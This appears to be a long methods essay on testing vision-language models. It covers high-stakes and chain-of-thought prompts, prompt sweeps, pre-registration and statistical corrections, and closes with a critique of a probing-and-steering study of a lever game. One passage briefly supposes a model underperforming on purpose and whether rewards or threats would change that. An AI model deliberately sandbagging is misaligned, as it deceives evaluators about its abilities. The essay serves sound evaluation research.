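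The first jump may have little to do with pressure, because the question changed from whether the name was visible to what the name was. None of the images contained the answer, so refusing was always right. Testing the same prompts on readable badges would show whether pressure also makes a model read more accurately or only makes it more willing to answer. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps this design, including images that lack the requested details, so it can't settle that question either.

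### Why urgency might help, and why it might not

The best argument for high-stakes framing is that it makes a model reason for longer. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that a prompt encouraging caution led GPT-OSS-20B, a text model, to hedge more and reason at greater length, and modestly improved its accuracy at the high reasoning setting. The paper attributes this to a change in style, not capability. But if the model gets more answers right, the prompt has elicited something. It would be more useful to know whether a plain request to reason for longer would have done as well.

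Framing might also work through associations in the training data. If careful answers follow serious requests in human writing, a serious request could make a careful answer more probable. When the model is shown a three-legged peacock, the framing would have to make it more likely to count the legs instead of recalling the usual number. If a model underperforms on purpose, a reward or threat might change that, but it could equally give the model a reason to keep underperforming.

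These prompts don't help if the model has no way to get from the information to the answer. A VLM that never learned to connect visual features with the names of dog breeds won't learn to do so from a prompt saying that someone's career depends on the answer. In the lever game, even steering rarely changed the model's answers about whether one lever-holder should let go, and a sentence about the danger of a wrong answer is a much less direct way to influence that decision.

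The answer format also matters. If the model has to answer in one word, an instruction to take care can change its hidden states but doesn't give it extra steps to re-examine the input. A tester should therefore try the framing both with and without room to reason. If the framing helps only when the model has room to reason, the right comparison is a neutral reasoning prompt.

### Measuring the side effects

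Refusals can make a framing look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 65 of 100 questions right under the plain prompt. Under a warning, it refuses 30 questions and gets 60 of the other 70 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered has risen from 65% to 86%, but its accuracy on all 100 has fallen from 65% to 60%. The tester should report both figures.

Longer answers can instead hide an improvement if more of them hit the token limit, as with reasoning prompts. The tester should therefore also compare the average answer length under each framing.

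Reversing the warning is a good way to test whether the model has become more accurate or has only changed its bias. When the model counts the people in the dinghy, one prompt could warn that someone may drown if the count is too low, and another that a second boat will go without life jackets if the count is too high. If the first mostly raises the counts and the second mostly lowers them, the model is shifting its answers to avoid the stated danger. If both bring the counts closer to the truth, and a neutral sentence of similar length doesn't, the framing has probably helped the model use what it sees.

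## Designing a prompt sweep and registering it in advance

If a tester tries only one chain-of-thought prompt and one high-stakes warning, the results apply to those two wordings, and other wordings of the same ideas may do much better or worse. A prompt sweep tests many variants on the same questions and models. Trying more variants also makes it more likely that one will succeed by luck, so a good design limits that risk while still covering many wordings.

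### How much the wording matters

Researchers first measured how much a prompt's form affects scores in text models. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. The choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so they recommended evaluating models on a set of prompts.

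In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) ran a prompt sweep on VLMs before comparing them with children on six cognitive tasks. They combined five small open-weight models, six tasks, four task framings and two output formats, which makes 240 cells (combinations of prompt, model and task). The output format hardly mattered on average, with accuracy at 46.9% when the prompt asked for a bare letter and 45.7% when it asked for structured output.

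Averages can hide large effects in single models. In separate tests with bigger changes to the prompt, chain-of-thought raised a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score from 29.6% with the baseline prompt to 57.0%, but lowered its vocabulary score from 71.8% to 48.2%. A prompt that cast the model as an expert raised InternVL 8B's score on visual pattern puzzles by 12.7 points and lowered InternVL 2B's by 20.3. Tan and colleagues picked the best and worst prompts after seeing the scores, so luck probably exaggerates these ranges somewhat.

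For their main experiment, they favoured a prompt whose lowest score across the models was as high as possible. That is sensible for comparing models fairly, but a tester looking for latent capability wants the best prompt for each model.

For *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) wrote ten paraphrases of a plain request to classify an image, each asking for a single class number. On 901 photographs of German traffic signs, Qwen-VL Max scored between 5.55% and 47.06% depending on the paraphrase. The standard error is below 2 points, so the spread is too large to be due to chance. Mesabah and colleagues suspect that the lowest scores come from answers in the wrong format.

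Mesabah and colleagues mainly asked whether models classify images better directly or by working through a decision tree. Their headline results use the first of ten prompt paraphrases, which was the best one on traffic signs for all three models. With it, Llama-3.2 11B scored 37.07% directly and 33.19% with the tree, a statistically significant difference. But Llama's average direct score over the ten paraphrases was only 16.57%, about half the tree's score. The significance test accounted for the choice of images but not the choice of prompt. The paper discloses all this, but only a plan that named the prompt beforehand could show that its score had not influenced the choice.

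### From a hypothesis to a list of prompts

Suppose a tester has 72 photographs of boats with enough life jackets for everyone on board, and an edited copy of each with one jacket too few. The tester always asks the model, "Are there enough life jackets for everyone on board?" A model that answers "yes" every time is right about all the originals and wrong about all the edited copies.

A usable hypothesis specifies the model, the kind of prompt, the direction of the change and the smallest change that matters. "Prompting will help" is too vague for any result to contradict. A usable version would be "Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to write down both counts before it answers raises its accuracy by at least 10 points in each condition."

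The tester then lists the prompts in families, such as four chain-of-thought prompts, four sets of worked examples and four high-stakes framings. If all four variants in a family help, the idea behind them is probably responsible, but if only one helps, the gain may come from its particular wording. The list has to include each prompt's exact text, with line breaks and system messages, and the position of the image. Combinations need their own entries because the effects of separate techniques don't simply add up. On a sentence-understanding task, Tan and colleagues got 43.4% from the smallest Qwen model with a structured layout alone and 35.4% with every technique at once.

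The unchanged question is the baseline, and it should be chosen as carefully as the scaffolds. If Mesabah and colleagues had used their worst paraphrase as the baseline, almost any sentence that fixed the answer format would have looked like successful elicitation.

A second comparison uses a neutral prefix, which is irrelevant text about as long as the scaffolds and in the same position. A few sentences about the history of the harbour would work, with no mention of counting, care or danger. If accuracy rises as much with the harbour history as with a warning about drowning, the warning's content did not cause the gain. Any single neutral text may affect accuracy in its own way, so two or three are better than one.

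The sweep also needs a positive control, a second task on which prompting is known to improve the same model. Without one, a null result could mean either that the scaffolds don't help with life jackets or that the parser was broken. For chain-of-thought and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, Dai and colleagues' card task is a good candidate, because written reasoning helped that model a lot on it. For few-shot examples, the pictures of edited animals would suit the larger Qwen3-VL models.

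High-stakes framing is harder to control for, because no task is well established as one where it makes VLMs more accurate. The tester can still check whether the framing has any effect on the model, such as changing answer length or refusal rate. Even if it does, a null result for high-stakes framing is weaker evidence than one for chain-of-thought.

### Fixing the rest of the test

The plan should identify the exact model files, or the dated version if the model is only available through a company's interface. It should also fix the image resolution, because a life jacket may not be visible at low resolution. Finally, it should state whether the tester will use greedy decoding or random sampling and, for random sampling, specify the temperature and the number of samples per question.

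The token limit and the scoring method must suit prompts that ask for reasoning. CoT-prefix scoring, for example, would make the comparison invalid. A pilot on images outside the test set shows whether the token limit and the parser work.

The plan must also specify how to handle responses that the parser can't read. In a study of text models, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*) reran each such item once, dropped it if the second response was also invalid, and discarded a model if over half of its responses were invalid. In a prompt sweep, dropping items is risky because it can inflate a prompt's score. If a prompt leads the model to ramble on difficult photographs, those photographs would be left out of its score. It is safer to count unreadable responses as errors, as Mesabah and colleagues do, and to report their share separately.

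Software errors can also look like findings. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a quick check that scrambles which answer belongs to which question and confirms that accuracy drops to chance. Its scripts also check that the option marked as correct in each prompt names the right object.

### What counts as a pass

"Above 50% in both conditions" sounds like a demanding criterion for the life-jacket question, and Majumdar and colleagues used the same rule for their lever game. With 72 photographs per condition, a model that flips a coin for every answer passes one condition if it gets at least 37 right. The probability is

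P(at least 37 of 72) = (1 − P(exactly 36)) / 2 = (1 − 0.094) / 2 ≈ 0.453.

Each prompt passes both conditions with probability 0.453² ≈ 0.205. If the results of the twelve prompts are independent, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.795¹² ≈ 0.94, so the tester would very likely find a "successful" prompt even if the model did not use the images.

Requiring at least 44 correct answers (61%) in each condition is much stricter. A coin-flipping model reaches 44 about 4% of the time in one condition and about 0.15% of the time in both, so the chance of a false success among twelve prompts is less than 2%. But this rule can also miss real ability. A model with a true accuracy of 70% in both conditions passes about nine times in ten, while one with a true accuracy of 60% passes only about one time in five.

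Whether a strict or a lenient criterion is more cautious depends on the claim, so the tester should choose the criterion based on the claim, before seeing any scores. Showing that prompting works requires a strict criterion, while a failure is more convincing if the model fails even a lenient one.

Reaching a set accuracy is not enough to show elicitation. If the model already scores 65% with the plain question, any prompt that doesn't lower accuracy will pass a threshold at or below that score. The criterion should also require an improvement over both the baseline and the neutral prefixes. The purpose of the test should determine how large that improvement must be, since a real gain of 2 points may be too small to matter.

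### The best of twelve prompts

Suppose all twelve prompts are equally good and the model's true accuracy is 50% under each. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 72 photographs is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 72) ≈ 5.9 points.

The highest of twelve independent results lies on average 1.63 standard errors above the true value, so the best prompt will look about 10 points better than it is (1.63 × 5.9 = 9.6). In practice, the prompts are tested on the same photographs, and a photograph that is difficult under one prompt is often difficult under the others. If the prompts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the exaggeration is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to about 7 points for ρ = 0.5.

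The tester can remove this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of photographs and measuring its accuracy on another, as when choosing a probe's layer. Each photograph and its edited copy must stay in the same set. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), a study of VLMs that perceive evidence but fail to act on it, follows this approach for its main prompts, which were fixed before the test began. It also labels one set of later prompts exploratory and keeps them out of its main comparisons.

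A tester who wants to report all twelve prompts needs to correct for the number of tests. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the probability of at least one false positive at 5% or less.

Results that look solid can lose significance after correction for multiple comparisons. *The Cost of Language* (2026) tested an intervention on Qwen2.5-VL-7B across six tasks. At one fixed strength, the combined result was significant (p = 0.025), but no single task remained significant after correction. A tester can make the correction less strict by planning fewer tests. Averaging the four wordings in each family leaves three comparisons instead of twelve, and the average often matches the hypothesis more closely.

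It helps to separate planned tests from unplanned ones. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) marks its planned comparisons and reports Holm-corrected results both over all 40 tests and over the 28 planned ones. In one comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 18 of 20 flawed cases under a different prompt, up from 15. The test was too small to show that the prompt helped, because the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gain runs from −7 to +37 points.

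### How many images the sweep needs

If separate sets of photographs are used for the two prompts, the number needed in each set is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires about 385 photographs per prompt by this formula, but the invented sweep has only 72 per condition.

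Running both prompts on the same photographs is more efficient. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) expresses the smallest difference that McNemar's test would detect 80% of the time in terms of *d*, the share of items that the model gets right under only one of the two prompts:

minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*d* / n).

If the two prompts lead to different results on 30% of the photographs, 72 photographs are enough to detect a difference of about 18 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 236. Correcting for twelve tests raises the smallest difference detectable with 72 photographs to about 24 points, and the number of photographs needed to detect 10 points to about 410. Choosing one prompt on separate images also helps here, because it leaves only one test, which needs no correction.

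The benefit of pairing varies. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared both calculations for 40 pairs of text models and found that the paired design needed 1.3 to 5.4 times fewer items, with a median of 2.15. A pilot can give a rough value of *d* for the prompts being tested.

Asking the same question many times is no substitute for adding new photographs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding models, ran each of 36 tasks 13 times. Runs of the same task were so similar that 13 of them gave only as much information as about one to five independent runs, depending on the model and the measure. Ten sampled answers about one dinghy reduce sampling noise, but they still test the model on only one dinghy, and so do several crops of the same photograph.

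When a sweep is too small, a result of "no significant difference" means little. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared three prompts for classifying documents. Its test set of 38,377 documents could measure differences to within about 0.35 points. Its test set of 1,001 could measure them only to within 1.2 to 2.4 points, and the study does not treat a null result on that smaller set as evidence of no effect.

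### Putting the plan on record

All these precautions depend on the tester making the choices before seeing the results. A pre-registration is a dated record of the hypotheses, prompt variants and pass criterion, made before the experiment. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found only four papers in the main archive of language-processing research that mentioned the practice, which was already common in medicine and psychology. The paper also lists questions to answer when pre-registering language-model experiments, covering the data, parameter settings, measures and analysis.

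In *Prompt-Hacking* (2025), Kosch and Feger compare adjusting a prompt until it gives the desired output to p-hacking, which means varying a statistical analysis until the result is significant. They had already used the term "prompt-hacking" in *Risk or Chance?* (2024). The 2025 paper is an opinion piece about using language models to analyse data, and it mainly advises against doing so. But its recommendations to register prompts and to document how they changed, including the ones that failed, suit a prompt sweep well.

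*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that, on text-annotation tasks, a researcher choosing among 18 models and a set of reasonable prompts could produce a false positive for 94.4% of false hypotheses. Prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so most of the risk seems to come from other factors, such as the choice of task and model. Trying many prompts can still mislead, because someone searching for a success needs only one prompt that happens to work.

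Pre-registration is weak when the model is already public, because a tester can run the whole sweep in private and then register only the prompts that worked. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the experiment and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. A setup that had produced a false effect in one model did not do so in the next in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

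Much of the protection on the second task may come from new random variation rather than the new model. Thomas and colleagues counted an effect as false when a model chose one of two options in at least 53 of 100 cases, although the true rate was 50%. Random answers would reach that threshold 31% of the time, so a false effect would fail to recur in 69% of cases by chance alone, close to the observed 73%.

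Waiting for the next model also changes the question, since a latent capability belongs to a particular set of weights. For a claim about an existing model, new images are a better safeguard. The tester registers the prompts and the method of obtaining the images before creating or collecting them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend confirming a finding on a new test set. If no new images are available, registration is still worthwhile as long as nobody has run the model on the old ones.

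Registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted add a date that the tester can't alter. Both also allow a registration to stay private for a time, which is useful if publishing the images early might put them into a model's training data. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* is more thorough than most studies here, with a dated plan that records exclusions, amendments and two failed predictions. But readers have to request the plan from the author, at least until its promised release, whereas a public registry would let them check it directly.

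A registered plan can change. If the token limit proves too low, the tester should raise it, report the change and give the reason. The tester can also add prompts after seeing the results, as long as the write-up labels them exploratory. If one of these prompts succeeds, its success should be treated as a hypothesis and tested on new images.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a plan can leave gaps and that registration can't stop someone determined to cheat. Registration also doesn't improve weak prompts. For that, they favour registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the experiment and the journal commits to publishing the result. Reviewers of a prompt sweep could then suggest better prompts before it is run.

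### Letting a program search for the prompt

Twelve prompts are a tiny sample of what a person could write, and automatic prompt optimisation covers far more. In a typical version, a language model proposes new prompts, a program scores each one on training images, and the language model receives the scores before proposing more. After a fixed number of rounds, the tester runs the best-scoring prompt on images that the search never used. Researchers at Google DeepMind described such a method for text models in 2023, and one of the best prompts it found for school mathematics was an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. Other methods adjust the prompt's vectors directly, as Fu and colleagues did with up to ten extra vectors.

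A search over hundreds of prompts is more likely to find one that works than a fixed sweep of twelve, and if it fails, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. The search also depends less on the tester's taste. With a fixed sweep, a sceptic can always object that the tester chose poor wordings.

Success is harder to interpret, because the search learns from labelled answers. If most of the boats in the training examples have too few jackets, the prompt it finds may simply push the model towards answering "no". A long prompt can also teach the task by stating a rule. The tester can check for such hints if the prompt is written in words, but not if it is a set of vectors. A fixed sweep makes it easier to tell what helped, because the tester chose how its prompts differ.

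Selection bias also grows with the number of prompts tried. On 72 photographs, the best of 500 equally good prompts would look about 18 points better than it really is if the errors were independent, compared with 10 points for the best of twelve. Separate test images are therefore essential.

Before a prompt search, the tester can register the search method, the starting prompts, the training images, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing the winning prompt, though not the wording the search will produce. As controls, the tester can run the winning prompt on blank images to see how much it gains from guessing, and repeat the search with shuffled answers to see what the procedure finds when there is nothing to learn. It makes sense to run the fixed sweep first, because its comparisons are clearer, and to add a search if the sweep fails.

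### A registration template

The template below adapts the questions from van Miltenburg and colleagues and from Thomas and colleagues to a prompt sweep. The entries on the right are for the invented life-jacket test, enlarged to detect a gain of 10 points.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Results seen so far | Pilot on 40 pairs of images, not used again. No model has seen the test images. |
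| Hypothesis | At least one scaffold raises accuracy by 10 points or more in both conditions. |
| Evidence that the information is available | The model counts people and jackets correctly when asked separately, on at least 80% of pilot images. |
| Model | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, exact file version, 16-bit precision. |
| Images | 100 pairs for choosing a prompt and 250 for testing. Each pair is a photograph with enough jackets and a copy with one too few. |
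| Scaffolds | Four chain-of-thought prompts, four sets of worked examples, four high-stakes framings. Full text attached. |
| Comparisons | Unchanged question and two neutral prefixes of matching length. |
| Positive control | Card task, direct answer against written reasoning. If the gain is below 20 points, the sweep is inconclusive for chain-of-thought. |
| Decoding and limits | Greedy decoding, 4,096 tokens, images at original resolution. |
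| Parsing | Last "yes" or "no" after "Answer:". Unreadable responses and refusals count as errors, with their share reported for each prompt. |
| Choice of prompt | Highest score on the 100 pairs, taking the lower of the two conditions. Ties go to the shorter prompt. |
| Pass criterion | On the 250 test pairs, at least 60% correct in each condition, and at least 10 points above the baseline and both neutral prefixes in each. |
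| Analysis | Exact McNemar test against the baseline in each condition, both p-values below 0.05. Differences reported with 95% intervals. |
| Exclusions | Image pairs that two people, working without the model's answers, judge to be unclear. |
| Stopping rule | One complete run. No images added after scoring begins. |
| Changes and additions | Every change dated and explained. Prompts added later are exploratory and can't meet the pass criterion. |
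| Public record | Registry, date, link, and the date on which prompts, images and raw outputs become public. |

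## A worked case with twelve prompts on the Relay Chain task

Majumdar and colleagues combine most of the steps described so far in one study. They probed and steered four open-weight VLMs with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then tried twelve prompts under a pass criterion fixed before they collected any data. They conclude that no prompt gets the models to act on what a player in a game has seen. Their detailed results don't fully support this conclusion, and one result is evidence against it.

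### Levers, gates and limited sight

Relay Chain is a set of episodes on an 11-by-11 grid. A traveller has to pass through two gates in turn to reach a goal, and each gate needs another player to hold a lever. Majumdar and colleagues call the lever-holders a₁ and a₂ and the traveller a₃. The model receives four to eight frames from an episode of 16 to 32 steps, then answers yes/no questions about one player, the protagonist.

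Players can see only five cells away. In the true-belief (TB) layout, the lever is within five cells of its gate, so the lever-holder can see whether the traveller crosses. In the false-belief (FB) layout, the lever is further away, so the lever-holder can't see the crossing. Each scenario has both layouts, with the same moves. The names come from psychology, but "false belief" is a little misleading here because the distant lever-holder lacks information and need not believe anything false.

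The traveller crosses in success scenarios and stops three cells short of the gate in counter scenarios. Majumdar and colleagues added the counter scenarios to distinguish a model that follows events from one that always gives the same answer. There are 100 success and 44 counter scenarios for a₁, and 100 success and 50 counter scenarios each for a₂ and a₃.

Each scenario has three questions. The belief question is whether the protagonist saw the event, and the knowledge question is whether it can tell if the event happened. The action question (called "intent" in the paper) is whether a lever-holder should release its lever now. The table shows the correct answers for a₁ and, in brackets, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy with no extra prompt.

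| Scenario | Saw the crossing? | Can tell whether it happened? | Should release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, lever near | Yes (100%) | Yes (100%) | Yes (0%) |
| Crossing, lever far | No (0%) | No (100%) | No (100%) |
| No crossing, lever near | No (100%) | Yes (48%) | No (100%) |
| No crossing, lever far | No (100%) | No (100%) | No (100%) |

Qwen2-VL, Gemma-4-E4B, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B and InternVL2.5-8B always answered "hold" to the action question for both lever-holders.

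In the other two columns, Qwen2-VL's answers contradict each other. After a crossing out of sight, it answered both that a₁ had seen the crossing and that a₁ could not tell whether it had happened. Majumdar and colleagues interpret the belief answers as following what happened and the knowledge answers as following what the player could see. Their interpretation of the knowledge answers fits the success scenarios better than the counter scenarios, where Qwen2-VL was right only about half the time when the lever was near the gate.

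### What the probes and steering found

To train the probes, Majumdar and colleagues showed each model a scenario with one of two opposing statements, for example that the protagonist saw the crossing or that it didn't. For each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer that collect information from other positions), they trained a separate logistic regression to distinguish the states produced by the correct statement from those produced by its negation. On held-out scenarios, accuracy for belief ranged from 78.1% in LLaVA-NeXT to 94.5% in Gemma-4.

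For steering, they chose the 56 heads with the best probes and changed each head's output *z* at the last position:

*z*′ = *z* + α · σ · *u*.

Here *u* is the probe's direction, σ is the usual spread of the outputs along it, and α is +10 or −10. They used half of the scenarios to train the probes and choose the heads, and the other half to measure the effect.

Switching between +10 and −10 along the belief direction changed 29% to 40% of the knowledge answers about a₁, similar to its effect on the belief answers. It changed at most 6% of the action answers, all from Gemma-4 and InternVL2.5. Averaged over the three protagonists, the best steering raised accuracy on the belief and knowledge questions by 2.7 to 10.6 points but barely changed accuracy on the action question. Majumdar and colleagues call this a routing failure, meaning that the network represents the belief but doesn't use it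 to answer the action question.

They tested several other explanations. Probes trained on random labels scored 47% to 52% in the three models they report, against 92% to 100% with the true labels. The same steering method raised accuracy by up to 60 points on CLEVR, a standard set of pictures of simple shapes, so it can change these models' answers. Steering at other positions in Qwen2-VL changed accuracy on the action question by at most 0.3 points. Steering Qwen2.5-VL-32B also left the action answers for a₁ unchanged, which makes it less likely that the result is limited to small models, but they did not run the twelve prompts on that model.

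Their tables show that steering along the *action* direction changed none of the action answers about a₁ in any of the four models, which weakens the conclusion about routing. This was supposed to be the positive control, because a direction that encodes the action should influence the action answer if anything does. Since it had no effect, we can conclude little about belief in particular from the failure of the belief direction.

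The models may have favoured "hold" so strongly that steering shifted the probabilities without changing the answer. Majumdar and colleagues reject this explanation because the unsteered answers are mixed, but the unsteered answers for the two lever-holders are always "hold". Measuring the probability of "release" under each setting would show whether steering had any effect that the answers don't reveal. InternVL2.5 is a partial exception. Steering along its knowledge direction changed 15% of the action answers about a₁, though it made them less accurate.

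The other controls don't settle the matter either. On CLEVR, steering along the direction for shape improved Gemma-4's counting by 60 points, while steering along the direction for count improved it by only 26. Steering evidently moved the model off its original answers, but a gain of that kind isn't evidence that information reached the right place.

They also tried removing the belief direction and found no change in the difference between TB and FB accuracy on the action question. One would expect this from a model that always answers "hold". In addition, they multiply the component to be removed by σ, so the setting they describe as ordinary removal takes out the whole component only when σ is 1.

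### Is the belief there to be elicited?

The written answers to the belief question give little sign that the models have the information a prompt would need to elicit. The models were right in 79% to 100% of TB cases but only 2% to 31% of FB cases, where they usually answered as if the lever-holder had seen a crossing that was out of its sight. Majumdar and colleagues present these figures as a positive control. The figures show that the models notice the crossing, but the action also requires knowing whether the lever-holder saw it.

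The probes are also weaker evidence than their accuracy suggests, because each probe reads hidden states from a prompt that already contains a statement about the belief. In one control, Majumdar and colleagues paired both statements with the same full view of the grid so that, as they describe it, the probe could use only the contrast between the texts. The accuracy of the best probes stayed within 2 points of the original, and they conclude that the probes don't exploit differences between the views. But if the wording alone is enough for the same accuracy, the probe may be relying on the statement and not the picture. A random-label control can't detect this, because the true labels do correlate with the wording. Blank images would have been a better test.

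A test of when the information appears in Qwen2-VL raises the same doubt. The best probe was already 100% accurate after the model had received only the first quarter of the episode. At that point the traveller has probably not reached the gate, so the frames can't yet show whether the lever-holder will see a crossing. The statement in the prompt is a simpler explanation for the perfect score.

The action question comes without any such statement, so the probes don't establish whether the hidden states contain the player's belief at that moment.

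The models' answers to the knowledge question provide better evidence. For a₁ in the success scenarios, Qwen2-VL and Gemma-4 were right every time in both layouts, and InternVL2.5 was right in 99% of TB and 89% of FB cases. These three models can evidently tell the layouts apart when asked a suitable question. LLaVA-NeXT did much worse, at 89% and 51%. So at least three of the four models had a capability that a prompt could bring out, though for a different reason from the one Majumdar and colleagues emphasise.

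### The twelve prompts

Each variant puts a prefix before the same action question. The families are the ones Majumdar and colleagues use, and the wording here is written for a lever-holder.

| Prompt | Family | What the prefix adds |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | Cost | Nothing (the baseline) |
| V1 | Cost | Releasing too early makes the team fail, holding too long only delays it |
| V2 | Cost | A cost of 2 for releasing before the crossing and 1 for holding after it |
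| V3 | Cost | Asks which action gives the team the best chance of success |
| V4 | Chain-of-thought | Identify what the player can perceive, consider the best action given that, then answer |
| V5 | Chain-of-thought | A wrong action may trap the traveller for good |
| V6 | Chain-of-thought | V4 and V2 together |
| V7 | Perception and rules | The five-cell limit, and how it determines whether the player can see its gate |
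| V8 | Perception and rules | Release only after directly perceiving that the crossing is complete, otherwise hold |
| V9 | Perception and rules | V7 and V2 together |
| V10 | Worked examples | Lever 2 cells from the gate, crossing seen, answer "yes" |
| V11 | Worked examples | The same, plus a lever 10 cells away, crossing unseen, answer "no" |

V5 is the only purely high-stakes prompt in the sweep. Majumdar and colleagues classify it as chain-of-thought, although it doesn't ask for any steps, so averaging the results by family would mix two quite different ideas.

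A bigger problem is that five of the eleven prefixes discourage releasing the lever too early, a mistake the models never made. V5 warns about trapping the traveller, which a lever-holder can do only by releasing too early. V1 does much the same, and V2, V6 and V9 make an early release twice as bad as a late one. To pass, a model had to start releasing the lever in the right cases, but these prompts mostly gave it more reasons to hold. The sweep has no reversed version in which holding on too long is the greater danger.

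The chain-of-thought prompts may not have produced any chain of thought. V4 tells the model to "identify" and "consider" things before answering yes or no, but doesn't tell it to write them down. Majumdar and colleagues took the answers from JSON, a structured text format, and don't report how much the models wrote first. If a model went straight to its JSON answer, V4 and V6 gave it no extra steps. The same applies to V7, which they summarise as an instruction to *state* what the player can see, although the full prompt only asks the model to identify it.

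V8 gives the model the decision rule, so a failure under V8 is more informative than a failure under V5. This holds only if the model can tell from the frames whether the traveller crossed and whether the lever-holder could see the crossing.

The worked examples are in words only and give the distance from lever to gate as a number, while the model has to read it off the grid. They also omit the case where the lever is near but there is no crossing. Both examples in V11 therefore fit a simpler rule, "release if the lever is near", even though the instruction after them is to respond to what the player perceives. A model following that rule would let go in front of a traveller who was still waiting at the gate.

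### Five passes or none

The registered criterion requires both TB and FB accuracy to exceed 50% for a lever-holder. Twelve prompts, four models and four protagonist conditions (a₁, a₂, a₃ and all protagonists together) make 192 cells. The criterion applies only to a₁ and a₂, so only 96 cells can pass, and eight of those belong to the baseline with no prefix.

Majumdar and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how many cells cleared the criterion. In the main text they report that no prompt "recovers belief-conditional action", and in an appendix they write that no lever-holder cell exceeds the thresholds. But in the caption to the chart of the full sweep, they count five cells that cleared the criterion. In a table comparing the models, they report that Gemma-4 reached 70/86 on a₂ with the explicit costs of V2. This must be one of the five, since both numbers are above 50 and the cell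 passes whichever order they are in.

In the caption, they discount the passes because only one has higher accuracy on TB than on FB, and its gap is about a tenth of the same models' gap on the belief question. The registered criterion doesn't include the sign or size of the gap. There is also no good reason to want a large gap. A perfect model would score 100% on both layouts and have a gap of zero, and a model that scored 95% on TB and 99% on FB would count as having a gap in the wrong direction. The gap on the belief question is large because the models do badly on its FB cases. Qwen2-VL scores 100% on TB and 20% on FB, a gap of 80 points.

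The headline claim therefore depends on a condition that Majumdar and colleagues seem to have added after seeing the results. Under the registered criterion, five of the 96 eligible cells passed.

### What a pass means for a₂

Some suspicion of those passes is still reasonable, because the criterion is too easy to satisfy. Take a₂, with 100 success and 50 counter scenarios, and assume that the sweep used this mix. Suppose a model pays no attention to the layout. It releases the lever in a share *s* of the success scenarios and a share *c* of the counter scenarios, whether or not the player can see the gate. Releasing is correct only after a crossing in the TB layout, so

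TB accuracy = [100*s* + 50(1 − *c*)] / 150,
FB accuracy = [100(1 − *s*) + 50(1 − *c*)] / 150.

Adding the two makes *s* drop out:

TB + FB = [100 + 100(1 − *c*)] / 150 ≤ 200/150 ≈ 133%.

A model that releases after half of the crossings and never otherwise (*s* = 0.5, *c* = 0) scores 67% on both layouts. It passes without using what the player can see. The table compares this policy with some others.

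| Policy for a₂ | TB | FB | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 33% | 100% | No |
| Release after every crossing | 100% | 33% | No |
| Release after half of the crossings | 67% | 67% | Yes |
| Release whenever the lever is near | 67% | 100% | Yes |
| Release only after a crossing in view | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Gemma-4 with V2, if 70/86 means TB/FB | 70% | 86% | Yes |

The counter scenarios cause this weakness. On success scenarios alone, a model that ignored the layout would have TB and FB accuracies that add up to 100%, so it could not exceed 50% on both except by luck. Majumdar and colleagues added the counter scenarios to expose models that always give the same answer, and the scenarios do that well in the unprompted results. But when the results are pooled into two averages, a model gets credit for holding whenever nothing happens, which is enough to lift a policy that ignores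 the layout above 50% on both.

Gemma-4 scored 70% on TB and 86% on FB, which add up to 156%, well above the limit of 133% for a model that ignores the layout. Its TB score means 105 correct answers, of which at most 50 can come from counter scenarios, so it must have released after at least 55 of the 100 crossings in view. Its FB score means 21 errors, so it released after at most 21 of the 100 crossings out of view.

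Those release rates differ by at least 34 points, with a standard error of about 6 or 7 points if the scenarios are independent. The scenarios probably resemble one another somewhat, which would make the true uncertainty larger. This cell is also the most striking of 96. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With this prompt, Gemma-4 appears to have taken some account of what a₂ could see.

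But Gemma-4 may have gone from always holding to releasing when the lever was near, without taking account of the crossing. A model that released whenever the lever was near would score 67% on TB, and Gemma-4's 70% is hardly better. To rule this out, we would need its accuracy on the 50 scenarios with a nearby lever and no crossing.

Majumdar and colleagues report accuracy separately for all four combinations of event and layout when there is no prefix, and argue convincingly that this is how to distinguish a constant answer from a sensible one. For the prompt sweep, they report two averages instead. Requiring more than 50% accuracy in each of the four combinations would have excluded every flawed policy in the table. The half-and-half policy would be excluded only narrowly, because it scores exactly 50% after a crossing and could exceed the threshold by chance.

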